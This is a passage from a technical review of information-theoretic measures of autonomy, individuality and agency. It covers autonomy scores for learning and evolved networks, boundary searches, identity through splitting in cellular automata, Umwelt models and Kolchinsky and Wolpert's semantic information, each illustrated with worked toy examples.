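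The other system is the model of autopoiesis, or self-production, that Varela, Maturana and Uribe published in 1974. A catalyst on a grid turns particles of substrate into links, the links join into a closed membrane around the catalyst, and new links replace those that decay. The membrane persists while its material changes, so it cannot be identified for long by listing its particles. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that their analysis casts doubt on the "seemingly innocent system-environment distinction" they started with. An earlier working paper on the same measure, by Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues, raised the possibility that autonomy is a defining concept of life. The glider is evidence against using A or A* alone to define life, since it gets the maximum score without doing anything to preserve itself.

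### Learning programs

Ingel and colleagues tracked the measures while programs learned by trial and error from rewards. In their first experiment, an agent moved on a five-by-five grid where food appeared in the corners and sometimes vanished before the agent arrived. The agent gained 10 points for reaching the food and lost 1 for each move. It had no obvious internal state to serve as S, so Ingel and colleagues first tried its location. They found the results hard to interpret and instead used the set of corners it was heading toward.

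As training went on, A* − A and the shared information rose, and the autonomy measures ended lower. If the food rarely vanished, the best policy was always to chase it, and the system's unique information fell to zero. Ingel and colleagues interpret the rise in A* − A as showing that the agent's destination had come to match the food's location. Such a rise would normally suggest that the agent had internalised its environment, but their more modest interpretation is more plausible because they defined the agent's state by its destination, so success at the task makes S resemble E.

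In the second experiment, a neural network with a memory had to reproduce the repeating sequence 2, 1, 1, which was invisible in each cycle with probability h. Ingel and colleagues trained 30 networks at each of 11 values of h and sorted the contents of the memory into 15 classes to obtain a discrete S. A was a small part of the total information about the memory's next state when h was 0.5 or less, and the dominant part when h was higher. A itself fell as h rose, but the total fell faster. Whether these networks became more autonomous as h rose therefore depends on whether A is measured in bits or as a share of the total.

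They also tested whether these measures predict behaviour. They corrupted a fifth of the visible symbols and compared each network's success with its unique information before the change. The two were more closely correlated at high h, as one would expect if unique information reflects reliance on memory. In a second test, they replaced the sequence with 2, 2, 2 and found no interesting relationship. Most networks copied the new sequence when they could see it and produced the old one when they could not.

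### Evolved networks that solve the same task

Albantakis asked whether systems that perform equally well can differ in autonomy. In a simulation, small neural networks evolved to steer an agent along a path where symbols marked left and right turns. In one condition, the two symbols had fixed meanings. In another, their meanings changed at random from trial to trial, so an agent did best by discovering and remembering them. A third condition used four symbols with changing meanings. All the networks' units were deterministic and binary, with at most four hidden units between the sensors and the motors.

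Albantakis ran 50 simulations of each condition and kept the 97 networks that completed every training path (50, 31 and 16 from the three conditions, respectively). These networks also completed two new paths. Their wiring varied widely, and every condition produced some networks with loops between hidden units and some without. Albantakis compared the networks on dozens of quantities, four of which matter most here.

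| Measure | How Albantakis calculated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, given four steps of sensor history | From activity during the task | Near 0 bits with fixed meanings, about 1 bit with changing ones, and very little variation within a condition |
| Causal A | By setting the network to all its states equally often | Higher with changing meanings, and considerable variation within each condition |
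| Contribution of hidden units to movements | By tracing the direct causes of each motor state | Considerable variation within each condition |
| Integrated information, Φ | By cutting the network in two and calculating what is lost | Always 0 without loops between hidden units |

The observed A thus depended on the task and hardly at all on how a network solved it. In the condition with two symbols of changing meaning, the one bit of A is probably the memory of which symbol means "left". The other measures differed between networks within a condition. The observed and causal versions of A correlated at 0.70, while the contribution of hidden units was unrelated to the other measures of autonomy. Neither nC nor A* − A differed much between conditions, and neither clearly correlated with Φ. Albantakis concludes that systems can behave equivalently and still differ widely in autonomy, and that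 causal measures are preferable when one knows the wiring.

The experiment supports this conclusion less directly than it seems to, because the 97 networks completed the same paths but didn't all behave alike. Some compensated for a missing memory by taking extra steps, and two of the 16 networks in the four-symbol condition ignored the turn symbols completely. Albantakis attributes the varying contribution of hidden units partly to different behavioural strategies. So the spread within a condition reflects differences in both wiring and behaviour.

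The causal version of A also measures something different. Bertschinger and colleagues set each state as often as it normally occurs, whereas Albantakis sets all states equally often, explicitly to remove any dependence on the environment's dynamics. Barnett and Seth's objection to effective information therefore applies here too. Suppose we add a hidden unit to a network, and the unit always starts at 0, keeps its value and affects nothing else. The network's behaviour and its observed A stay the same, but its causal A rises by one bit because the procedure also sets the unit to 1. Systems can therefore differ in causal A because of states they never enter in their environments.

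Albantakis and Tononi (2019), in *Causal Composition*, present a cleaner case with no environment. They examined all 40,320 systems of three binary elements in which every state has exactly one predecessor, and focused on those that cycle through all eight states. In each of these, the current state fully determines the next, so A and A* are both 3 bits. Yet Φ differs among these systems and is zero in some.

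In an ordinary three-digit binary counter, the last digit flips at every step whatever the other two are, so cutting the links from them to the last digit loses nothing, and the counter is not an integrated whole. If the counter instead runs through 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101 and 100, each digit's next value depends on the other digits, and no digit can be cut off in this way without loss. The two counters are the same system in a description that records only the order of the eight states and not their digits. Albantakis and Tononi infer that systems with equivalent overall dynamics can differ in their capacity for autonomy and agency. This inference also requires the premise that an autonomous system must be an integrated whole, which many theorists accept but which is not part of A or A*.

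## Finding where the system ends and the environment begins

Calculating A, A* or nC requires first dividing the world into a system and an environment. Krakauer and colleagues instead use the measures to look for that division. They wanted a procedure that visitors to another planet could follow while knowing almost nothing beforehand about what its living things are like.

A researcher starts with repeated measurements of many variables, such as chemical concentrations, numbers of cells of each type or the firing rates of neurons. The researcher groups these into fewer variables, assigns some to a candidate system and leaves the rest as its environment, then moves variables into the system one at a time. If A* (how much the system's present state predicts about its next one) rises and nC (how much the environment adds to that prediction) falls, the new variable probably belongs to the individual.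 Trying every possible division is rarely practical. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 divisions, which is more than a million for 20 variables.

### Adding variables one at a time

Suppose two fair bits swap values at each step. There is also a coin that someone tosses at each step, a bit that copies the coin, and an unrelated bit that never changes.

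| Variables in the system | A* | nC | A* per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One swapping bit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both swapping bits | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both, and the coin | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Both, and the bit that copies the coin | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Both, and the unrelated bit | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The current value of one swapping bit doesn't help predict its next value, which comes entirely from the other bit. Together, the two bits completely determine their future, so adding the second bit raises A* and lowers nC. Adding the coin changes neither measure, and adding the bit that copies the coin only makes the system less closed.

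The last row shows a difficulty. The unrelated bit never interacts with the swapping pair, but including it raises A* because it predicts its own future. Krakauer and colleagues proved that this is general. If D is the added variable, then

new A* = old A* + I(D';S|S') + I(S',D';D|S)

Neither added term can be negative, so A* cannot decrease as the system expands, and the same holds for A. Maximising autonomy alone would therefore never give a reason to leave anything out of the system.

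Non-closure can move in either direction. If R is what remains of the environment after D has joined the system, then

new nC = old nC − I(S';D|S) + I(D';R|S,D,S')

The first change is the influence of D on the old system, which is now internal, and the second is whatever influence D receives from outside. Suppose a bit copies its neighbour, and the neighbour copies a coin tossed at each step. Adding the neighbour to the system removes one bit of outside influence and brings in another, so nC stays at 1. This is a reason to leave the neighbour outside, even though it completely determines the first bit's next state.

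### Where to stop

In the 2014 preprint, the individual is the largest set of processes whose ability to predict its own future would not improve if anything were added. Krakauer and colleagues illustrate this with an animal. Adding its metabolism to its motor system should improve predictions of its behaviour, whereas adding another animal's limbs should not. But the other animal's limbs are partly predictable from their own present state, so adding them would raise A*, just as the unrelated bit did. The example works only if the original animal's future remains the thing being predicted, but A* measures how well the future of the whole enlarged system can be predicted.

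A better rule also requires nC to fall. This would exclude the unrelated bit, which leaves nC at zero, and the other animal's limbs, provided they don't influence the first animal.

Even this rule can fail when variables matter only in combination. Take four bits that follow the rules

a' = b XOR c XOR d, b' = c, c' = d, d' = a XOR b

and start them in a random state. Together they determine their own future, so A* is 4 and nC is 0. But each bit alone has an nC of 1, and adding any one of the others leaves nC at 1 or raises it to 2. The search therefore stops at a single bit wherever it starts. A looser rule would accept any addition that raises A* without raising nC. Under that rule, a search that starts from c can add d, b and a in turn, with A* rising to 1, 2 and then 4, whereas a search that starts from a still stops at once. The boundary would then depend on where the search began, and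 the looser rule would also let the unrelated bit back in.

In the 2020 journal version, Krakauer and colleagues say that finding precise boundaries would require a penalty on the system's size. They do not specify the penalty and leave an optimal search algorithm to future work. They say they aim to provide several informational views of individuality, not to find the best division.

One simple way to penalize larger groups is to divide the score by the number of variables. Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* for groups of species in a simulated ecosystem, the Tangled Nature model. In this model, a species' reproductive success depends on the populations of the species it interacts with, and mutation creates new species. They ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations for each mutation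 rate, and calculated A* per species for groups of different sizes. The best size for a unit depended on the mutation rate. At rates up to 0.03, groups of five or six species had the highest average score. At 0.042 and 0.045, close to the rate beyond which no stable populations form, single species scored highest.

These are averages over many groups, so they identify a typical size, not the boundary of any particular group. Dividing by size only partly solves the problem of the unrelated bit. It removes the reward for adding the bit but gives no reason to exclude it, since the swapping pair in the table scores 1 per variable with or without it.

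### Organisms, colonies and vortices

The journal version associates each measure with a kind of individual.

| Kind | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organismal | A* | A complex organism that carries much information about its surroundings, as well as information of its own |
| Colonial | A | Microbes that hold little information about their surroundings and regulate themselves through continual interaction with them |
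| Environmentally determined | nC | Vortices that a temperature gradient produces in a fluid |

Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?* illustrates the range with a rabbit, bees in a hive and a tornado, which isn't biological. A high nC is also an odd mark of individuality, since a bit that merely copies its environment has the highest value possible for a one-bit system. In the preprint, Krakauer and colleagues had interpreted a high nC as a sign of having chosen the wrong unit.

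They also changed their measure for colonies from A* − A to A. For the XOR system, A* − A is negative, while A is 1, which fits their description of colonies better. The journal version still uses A* − A, but to compare what a system already encodes about its environment with what it must obtain through continuing interaction.

To show how the kinds shade into each other, Krakauer and colleagues simulated one system variable and one environment variable, each with the value +1 or −1. Leaving out a constant bias, the probability that the system's next value is +1 is

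1 / (1 + exp(−2(αs + βe + γse)))

where s and e are the present values. A large α makes the system keep its value, a large β makes it copy the environment, and a large γ makes it follow an XOR rule. Organismal individuality is high when α dominates, and colonial individuality remains high when γ does.

With β dominant, the result depends on the environment. If the environment takes a random value at each step, a system that copies it perfectly has an A* of 0 and an nC of 1. In simulations where the environment keeps its value at about 98% of steps, the same system has an A* of 0.87 and an nC of only 0.13, because its last value usually predicts its next one. A is zero in both cases. Krakauer and colleagues describe the system in the slower environment as having internalised information from its environment. But its mechanism is the same in both, and it would lose nearly all its apparent individuality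 if the environment began to vary quickly. A* alone therefore cannot distinguish an organism that anticipates its surroundings from a passive object in surroundings that change slowly.

The choice of measure also affects where the boundary falls. Krakauer told the Santa Fe Institute that what we find "depends on what the observer is capable of seeing", and compared natural selection to a measurement that favours one form of individual. A bee and its hive can both count as individuals, and a biologist can have reasons to study either.

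### Actions and perceptions of moving patterns

The boundary procedure compares fixed sets of variables, so it cannot follow a glider as it moves across the Game of Life grid. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* explains that identifying gliders separately at each step and then matching them up usually fails when similar patterns collide, because there is no way to determine which earlier glider, if any, a later one continues. The paper therefore starts from patterns that already extend through time.

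*Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) defines actions and perceptions for spatiotemporal patterns, which specify the values of particular cells at particular times. An entity-set is the collection of patterns counted as entities, and any independent criterion can be used to choose it. One candidate criterion requires every part of a pattern to make every other part more probable. This reflects the fact that partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones, but soap bubbles also satisfy it, so it cannot be enough for agency.

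Biehl and Polani define action by comparing an entity with others that could have been there. This lets them speak of action even though a complete pattern already includes everything the entity did, and the automaton's rules determine what happens everywhere, if only as probabilities. An entity acts at a given time if another entity could have occupied the same cells, in exactly the same surroundings, and then differed from it at the next step. An observer who is part of those surroundings can't predict the entity's next step.

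Perception can be defined by comparing entities that share the same past. Surroundings that lead to the same probabilities for the entity's next step are grouped together as one perception. Suppose the environment consists of two bits, and a one-bit system flips only when both are 1. The environment has four states, but the system has only two perceptions, "both are 1" and "anything else". The system's own dynamics therefore determine how its environment is coarse-grained.

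The familiar one-bit systems show how the two definitions come apart:

- A bit that copies an independent coin perceives the coin but never acts, because the coin settles its next value.
- A bit that keeps its value beside an unrelated coin acts but perceives nothing, since either face of the coin has the same effect.
- A bit that takes the XOR of itself and an independent coin does both.

Biehl and Polani proved that a system with fixed variables can act exactly when H(S'|E) is greater than zero, which is the condition for non-heteronomy. A moving pattern can also act by occupying different cells at the next step, which a system with fixed variables cannot do.

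This definition of action is very weak. A bit that never changes acts at every step, and a purely random bit can too. Biehl and Polani rely on the choice of entity-set, or on a definition of goals they do not yet have, to exclude random events. Their definition of action does not depend on what a particular observer knows, but someone still has to choose the entity-set. To make perceptions unique, they also require that two entities in the set with the same past never both occur in a single run and then differ.

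### Identical copies, splitting and merging

Organisms reproduce, so a criterion for individuals should be able to tell a parent's offspring apart even if they are identical. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) argues that no measure of their contents can do this, because two exact copies contain the same information and a very short program can compute either from the other. They can be distinguished by intervention, since changing one affects its own future but need not affect the other's.

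The paper proves that a record of what happened is not enough, using two automata whose cells each hold two bits. Under the first rule, nothing ever changes. Under the second, the first bit of each cell stays in place and the second moves one cell to the right at each step. If all the second bits start at 0, the two automata produce identical runs, and both can contain the same two copies of a pattern. Setting some second bits in the left-hand copy to 1 eventually changes the right-hand copy under the second rule but not under the first.

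The criterion also has to measure how much information about a change reaches the places it affects, not just which interventions have an effect. In another pair of automata, a pattern moves across the grid and every intervention affects the same places in both. But one automaton carries the changed content forward intact, while the other reduces it to a single bit per cell.

Doubrovinski measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces one thing from another, which applies to a single run and does not require probabilities. The main definitions share a threshold of k bits:

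- A lineage is a sequence of regions, one for each time step. From one step to the next, at most k bits are needed to compute either region's contents from the other's. A short program can also locate each later region and recover most changes made to an earlier one.
- Two lineages belong to the same individual at a given time if changes to one can be recovered from the other, either directly or through intermediate lineages.
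- A split occurs when one individual has two or more successors, and a merger when two or more individuals have the same successor.

A lineage can replace all its material and still continue if it changes gradually and carries changes forward. Doubrovinski applies this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one while someone stores the old ones and builds a second ship from them. A change to the original ship can reach both later ships, but a change to the stored planks reaches only the reassembled ship, and a change to the repaired hull reaches only the repaired ship. One individual has become two, and nothing in this account, including the ships' contents, makes either one the original.

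The main example is the parity rule on a square grid, under which each cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are 1. A single 1 on an empty grid becomes four after one step, one on each side of the original position. After two steps there are still four, now two cells away, because every other cell had an even number of neighbours that were 1. Changing the eastern 1 has effects that spread by at most one cell per step. The western 1 moves away at the same speed, so those effects never reach it.

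Doubrovinski proved the general result that a square pattern with sides of q cells splits into four separate individuals by step q, and that at every later step whose number is a power of two, each of the four regions holds an exact copy of the parent. The split appears for thresholds from a small constant up to roughly q² bits, the amount of information the parent's square can hold. This range measures how robust the split is. Krakauer's measures follow fixed sets of variables from one step to the next, so they do not represent such a history of splitting.

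The parity rule is less helpful for deciding which regions are individuals. Doubrovinski calls a region autonomous if changes to it are fully preserved in a later region while changes to the cells just around it are not. For a four-by-four square with a border one cell wide, the border passed no information to the later region after 8, 16, 24 or 32 steps, but passed up to 12 bits at other times. Every four-by-four square in the grid gives the same result, so the rule doesn't single out any of them as an individual.

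The rule is also linear, which means that the effect of a change does not depend on what surrounds it. The example therefore cannot show a boundary shifting with the environment. Doubrovinski suggests looking for a rule with membranes that repair themselves, and lists this as an open problem. (Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, formulated the paper's definitions, proved its results and wrote its text. Doubrovinski proposed the main ideas and directed the revisions.)

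### Testing patterns in unfamiliar surroundings

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, considered information measures of individuality hard to implement and used survival as their test. They worked with Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life whose cells take values between 0 and 1. They looked for rules and starting states that produce a sensorimotor agent, their term for a pattern that can form itself, hold together and move among obstacles. The agent has no predefined body or sensors, and an obstacle can affect it only by destroying the part that touches it.

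Many gliders that people had previously found in Lenia were stable in an empty grid but often died when they hit an obstacle. Random rules seldom produce moving patterns at all, and small changes to a good rule can ruin it. Hamon and colleagues therefore built up the difficulty gradually. Each search began with 40 random sets of parameters and then repeated these steps 120 times:

1. Choose a target position, usually a little further away than any pattern had reached.
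2. Take the earlier parameters whose pattern came closest to it.
3. Adjust the rule and the starting state by gradient descent (repeated small changes that reduce the error), so that a compact pattern ends up at the target after 50 time steps.
4. Test the result among several random arrangements of obstacles and store the position it reaches.

Nearby targets were in open space. Later targets were in the half of the grid that contained eight randomly placed discs, so a pattern could reach them only if it recovered from collisions.

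To count as an agent, a pattern had to remain a single compact object, travel a minimum distance and survive at least 95% of 50 test runs. Each run lasted 2,000 steps and had 24 obstacles, one directly in the pattern's path. Ten guided searches and ten random ones, with about the same number of simulations, gave the following totals.

| | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter sets produced | 1,600 | 117,000 |
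| Stable moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Sensorimotor agents | 261 | 20 |

Nine of the ten guided searches found at least one agent. The guided method's main advantage was finding moving patterns. Among the patterns that moved stably, 54% from the guided searches and 67% from the random ones passed the obstacle test, although 30 patterns are too few for a firm comparison. The guided searches also found patterns that moved faster among obstacles. A further experiment showed that training with obstacles made patterns more robust than training with distant targets alone.

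Hamon and colleagues then put the ten best patterns through 45 tests in conditions absent from training. The tests varied the number, size and speed of the obstacles, the timing and noise of cell updates, the starting state and the pattern's scale. The patterns almost always survived among up to 48 obstacles. They also survived when only a random subset of cells updated at each step. Fast-moving obstacles and strong noise often destroyed them, and some died when shrunk to 15% of their original size. When the researchers erased part of a pattern by hand, the pattern regrew and changed direction, which suggests how it avoids obstacles without a separate sensor or controller.

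These tests are stronger evidence of self-maintenance than a high A* in a single environment, because a pattern could score well on A* just because nothing disturbed it. But the survival rate depends on which disturbances the researchers chose. A pattern can be robust among still obstacles but fragile among fast ones, and there is no neutral mixture of the two that would give it a single correct score.

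Several patterns also kept their separate shapes when placed in a grid with copies of themselves, even though they had developed alone and all their cells followed the same rule. In some cases, a collision produced a third pattern that moved and survived like the other two. Hamon and colleagues identified these individuals by appearance. Doubrovinski's criterion would require changing one of them and checking how much of the change reached the others.

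The tests provide less evidence of goals. The researchers set target positions for the search, which altered the rules until a pattern reached the target. A finished pattern had no target, and its robustness score measured only whether it was still a single compact object at the end of the run.

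## Grouping states of the environment by what they do to the system

Most of the measures so far coarse-grain the system and take the description of its environment as given. One can instead leave the system as it is and group the states of its environment by what they do to it. Biehl and Polani's perceptions group environmental states this way, based only on the system's next step. Two other proposals consider effects beyond the next step. One groups environmental states by what the system can ever detect, and the other by the information it needs to survive.

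### What the system can detect

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. A bee and a person in the same meadow have different Umwelten. Ay and Löhr (2018) formalize the idea in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*. In their model, the world affects the agent's sensors, the readings update its internal state, the agent selects an action based on that state, and the action changes the world. An outside observer can often tell apart world states that look the same to the agent.

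One way to find the differences that matter is to start by grouping all world states that produce the same sensor reading (or the same probability of each reading, if the sensor is noisy). One then splits any class in which some members are more likely than others to lead into another class under some available action, and repeats this until no class needs splitting.

Suppose the world cycles through four states, 1→2→3→4→1, and the agent only watches.

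| Sensor lights up at | Grouped by reading | After one round of splitting | Final classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | {1, 3}, {2, 4} | no change | {1, 3}, {2, 4} |
| 4 only | {1, 2, 3}, {4} | {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |

If the sensor lights up at states 2 and 4, light and dark alternate, so the present reading is enough to predict all later ones, and two classes suffice. If it lights up only at state 4, a dark reading is not enough to predict when the sensor will next light up. State 3 needs its own class because it leads to state 4, and state 2 then needs one because it leads to state 3. The second sensor gives less information per reading (0.81 bits instead of 1), but predicting its readings requires a finer description of the world.

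The final classes are closed in the same sense as a closed description of a system, because the present class and the agent's action together fix the probabilities of the next class. When a world has infinitely many states, a list of classes can leave something out. Ay and Löhr therefore work with distinctions, which are sets of world states whose membership can be decided from the class alone. Two classes give 4 distinctions and four classes give 16, including the empty set and the set of all world states.

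The splitting procedure relies on the world's own rules, which the agent has no direct access to. For the Umwelt itself, Ay and Löhr prefer a grouping called sensory equivalence. Two world states are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for all future readings, whatever sequence of actions the agent performs. This can be coarser than the grouping that results from splitting, as in their example of a world with five states:

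- State 1 leads to 2 or 3 with equal probability.
- States 2 and 3 both lead to 4.
- States 4 and 5 never change.

The sensor always reads 0 in state 2 and 1 in state 3. In the other three states, its reading is a fair coin toss. An agent that starts in state 1, 4 or 5 receives an endless series of fair coin tosses, so these three states are equivalent. The splitting procedure still separates state 1 from the other two, because state 1 leads to states that have classes of their own.

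Ay and Löhr proved that one can change the world's rules so that this difference disappears. The new rules produce exactly the same readings for every sequence of actions, and they make the sensory equivalence classes closed. In the example, letting state 1 lead straight to 4 is enough. The result is a minimal world model, which predicts everything the agent could observe and makes no distinction that the agent could not detect. The proof assumes that the sensors and the world's response to each action are continuous, and that the space of world states is compact (roughly, bounded and including its own edges). Every finite world meets these conditions. For worlds that are not compact, Ay and Löhr obtain a similar result with less well-behaved rules.

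Such a model can predict perfectly and still be wrong about the world, as the altered rule for state 1 is. The proof also shows only that the model exists, not that a given animal has anything like it inside. Ay and Löhr leave open how an agent's body would make the distinctions they attribute to it.

What an agent can do affects what it can detect. Suppose that a closed box may or may not contain food and never opens by itself. "Full" and "empty" are different world states for an agent that can open the box, since opening it leads to different readings, but they are the same state for an agent that can't. A passive observer can still have a rich Umwelt, whereas an agent without sensors has none. However much Ay and Löhr's "blind actor" changes the world, every world state is equivalent for it because it never receives a reading.

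An Umwelt therefore depends on the agent's sensors, its possible actions and the rules of its world, not on anyone's interests, although someone has to supply the detailed world states to be grouped. Its main weakness as a basis for agency is that every detectable difference counts equally. If a bacterium can tell two sugar concentrations apart, they belong to different classes even if the bacterium would do equally well in both.

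### What the system needs to know

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, group environmental states by whether the differences between them matter to the system's survival. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing. To calculate it, one chooses a system S, an environment E, the joint probabilities of their starting states, and a time τ at which to check on the system. The calculation then has four steps:

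1. Choose a viability function, V, which expresses as a number how well the system exists at time τ.
2. Scramble some of the information that the system has about its environment at the start.
3. Let the scrambled and unscrambled versions run until τ and compare their viability.
4. Repeat this for every possible way of scrambling, and find the one that removes the most information without changing the viability.

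For the viability function, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

V = −H(S at time τ)

They choose it because an organism has far fewer ways of being alive than dead. They cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* cell outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. A system whose state is very uncertain is unlikely to be in one of so few living states. For example, if a system has 2²⁰⁰ possible states and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are viable, an entropy of 150 bits limits its chance of being in a viable state to about one half.

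The scrambling uses a coarse-graining φ, this time of the environment. After scrambling, the system's starting state depends only on the class that the environment is in:

p̂(s|e) = p(s|φ(e))

If φ gives every environmental state its own class, scrambling changes nothing. If it puts them all in one class, the system starts with no information about its environment. An intermediate φ might put two possible food locations in the same class. An animal that knew which of the two had the food would then start with a memory that matches one or the other at random. Scrambling breaks some of the correlation between the system and its environment, but doesn't change how often each state of either one occurs.

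Each φ preserves a certain amount of information and leads to a certain viability. The information/viability curve shows the highest viability achievable with each amount of preserved information. The optimal intervention is the φ that preserves the least information while keeping viability at its original level. The information it preserves is the semantic information, and semantic efficiency is the ratio of semantic information to all the information the system originally had. The classes of the optimal φ coarse-grain the environment, keeping only the differences that matter to the system. Sometimes several coarse-grainings are equally good, for instance if an animal knows about two sources of food but has time to reach only one.

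This procedure measures stored semantic information, which the system already has at the start. A bacterium swimming toward sugar depends more on information it picks up on the way. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert define observed semantic information by scrambling the environment's influence on the system at every step. The information being scrambled is I(S';E|S), the non-closure term nC from the measures of autonomy, summed over all the steps. Here, the part of nC that keeps the system alive is evidence of agency, which fits the earlier conclusion that an agent's description must let in some information from the environment.

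### A food-seeking agent

Kolchinsky and Wolpert demonstrate the calculation on a simple agent in a row of five locations. One unit of food is equally likely to be at any of them. The agent starts at location 3, knowing exactly where the food is, and moves one location per step toward its target. It eats as soon as the food is at its own location or an adjacent one. It starts fully fed, with a satiation level of 5, which drops by one each step it doesn't eat. It dies when the level reaches zero. The time of interest, τ, is step 5.

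The agent has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about which of five equally likely locations contains the food. But food at locations 2, 3 or 4 is within reach from the start, so the agent eats it whatever its target is. The optimal φ therefore merges these three locations and keeps 1 and 5 separate. The three classes have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which gives 1.37 bits of semantic information and an efficiency of about 0.6.

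No coarser grouping works. If φ merged 1 with 3, an agent with food at 1 would sometimes target 3, stay where it was and starve. Merging 1 with 2 would be harmless, since an agent that goes to 2 can reach food at 1. But 3 and 4 would then need a class without 2, and the total would rise to 1.52 bits.

This agent needs 1.37 bits, which is more than the task requires. An agent built to go to 2 if the food is at 1, and to 4 otherwise, would always eat. It would need to know only whether the food is at 1, which is 0.72 bits. Semantic information therefore depends on how a system uses what it knows, as well as on its environment.

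Completely scrambling the agent's knowledge lowers its viability by 22.1 bits, mostly through starvation. When the target is unrelated to the food, the agent starves in 6 of the 25 combinations of food and target, and the model assigns the dead state an extra 100 bits of entropy. Dividing 22.1 by the 2.32 bits that the agent knew gives about 9.5, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the thermodynamic multiplier. The minimum work needed to acquire one bit of information could instead lower the system's entropy by one bit. The agent's knowledge therefore raises its viability about 9.5 times as much as the minimum work needed to acquire that knowledge could have done directly.

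In another of their examples, one bit tells a system which of two places has a hamburger containing a million joules of energy. Without that bit, the system gets half a million joules less on average, which at room temperature is more than 10²⁶ times the minimum energy a bit requires.

When the agent's behaviour was reversed so that it moved away from the food, it still had 1.37 bits of semantic information, but their value was −13.7 bits and the multiplier was −5.9, because the agent would have done better without them. The amount of semantic information therefore measures how much of the agent's knowledge affects its survival, whether it helps or harms.

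### The viability function, the timescale and the starting distribution

Some of these results depend more than others on the choice of viability function. If we define viability as the probability of being alive at step 5, the best grouping is still {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}, and the semantic information is still 1.37 bits, but the value of the information becomes a probability of about 0.24 instead of a number of bits. The multiplier is more sensitive to this choice, because it depends on the 100 bits of entropy that Kolchinsky and Wolpert assigned to death. Doubling that number would roughly double the multiplier, and setting it to zero would mean that starving no longer counted as a loss in itself.

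A system can also have high negative entropy, meaning that its state is very predictable, without being alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so turning one into the other need not lower viability by this measure. Using the probability of being in a viable state would avoid these problems, but it requires a list of the viable states, which nobody can produce for *E. coli*. They also consider distance from thermal equilibrium, but this has no general definition for systems such as Bénard cells, which are in contact with a hot and a cold plate and so have no equilibrium to compare with.

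Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function from outside, though they hope that someone will be able to derive it from the system's dynamics. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, call it endogenous, and Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, call it an emergent property of the system and its environment. Kolchinsky is a co-author of both later papers. These descriptions are compatible if the first refers to the choice of function and the others to its value. For example, how long a forager lives depends on the forager and its surroundings, not on the observer, but the researcher decides that lifetime is the right quantity to calculate.

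The timescale matters even more in the food-seeking model. The agent can't starve before step 5, so until then its knowledge makes no difference to whether it is alive. There is only one unit of food, so the agent starves within a few steps after step 5, regardless of what it knew. Its knowledge therefore affects survival only during a short period around the chosen τ. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest timescales between about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and 100 years.

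The starting distribution can change the answer completely, even if the agent and the rules stay the same and the agent always knows exactly where the food is:

| Where the food can start | Information the agent has | Semantic information | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five locations | 2.32 bits | 1.37 bits | 0.6 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |

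By this measure, the same mechanism is an agent in some environments and not in others. This is reasonable if agency is relative to the environment, but it makes the choice of distribution important. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's three informal examples also depend on that choice.

| System | Environment | Time | How to scramble | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Fields | 1 year | Swap rocks between fields | Very low |
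| Hurricane | The Caribbean in summer | 1 hour | Move hurricanes to other places with warm sea and cool air | Low |
| Food-caching bird | A forest | 1 year | Put birds in random surroundings | High |

The rock survives because it changes slowly, and the hurricane survives because its new surroundings supply the same energy. The bird is more likely to die because its memory of where it hid its food is useless in the wrong surroundings.

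The hurricane's low value depends on including only warm seas in the starting distribution. Suppose the distribution instead covers regions of air across the Atlantic and its coasts, with hurricanes over warm water and calm air over land. The state of the air is then correlated with the surface below. Scrambling this correlation would put some hurricanes over land, where they would soon weaken. If viability reflects the survival of storms, the correlation now has a positive value over a day or two, although a hurricane still does nothing that resembles using information. Ruling out such cases requires either restricting the starting distribution or using observed semantic information and showing that the system responds to changes in ways that help it persist. Other theorists require self-maintenance to be a feature of the system's organisation, not just a number that stays high.

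### Searching for agents

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. They propose that agents could be found automatically by trying different boundaries and timescales and choosing those that maximise this measure. This resembles the search for individuals by measures of autonomy, except that the candidate system must also use its information to survive. They left the search and the choice of which measure to maximise to future work. The later models described below do not include the search either, because their boundaries were chosen in advance.

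The choice of measure would matter a great deal. If we treat two food-seeking agents in separate worlds as one system, and both worlds as its environment, the semantic information doubles to 2.74 bits and its value doubles to 44.2 bits. Maximising either quantity would favour combining unrelated agents, just as maximising A\* favoured adding unrelated variables. The thermodynamic multiplier would stay at 9.5, so maximising it would favour neither merging the agents nor keeping them separate. The value and the multiplier also distinguish the agent that seeks food from the one that avoids it, but the amount of semantic information does not.

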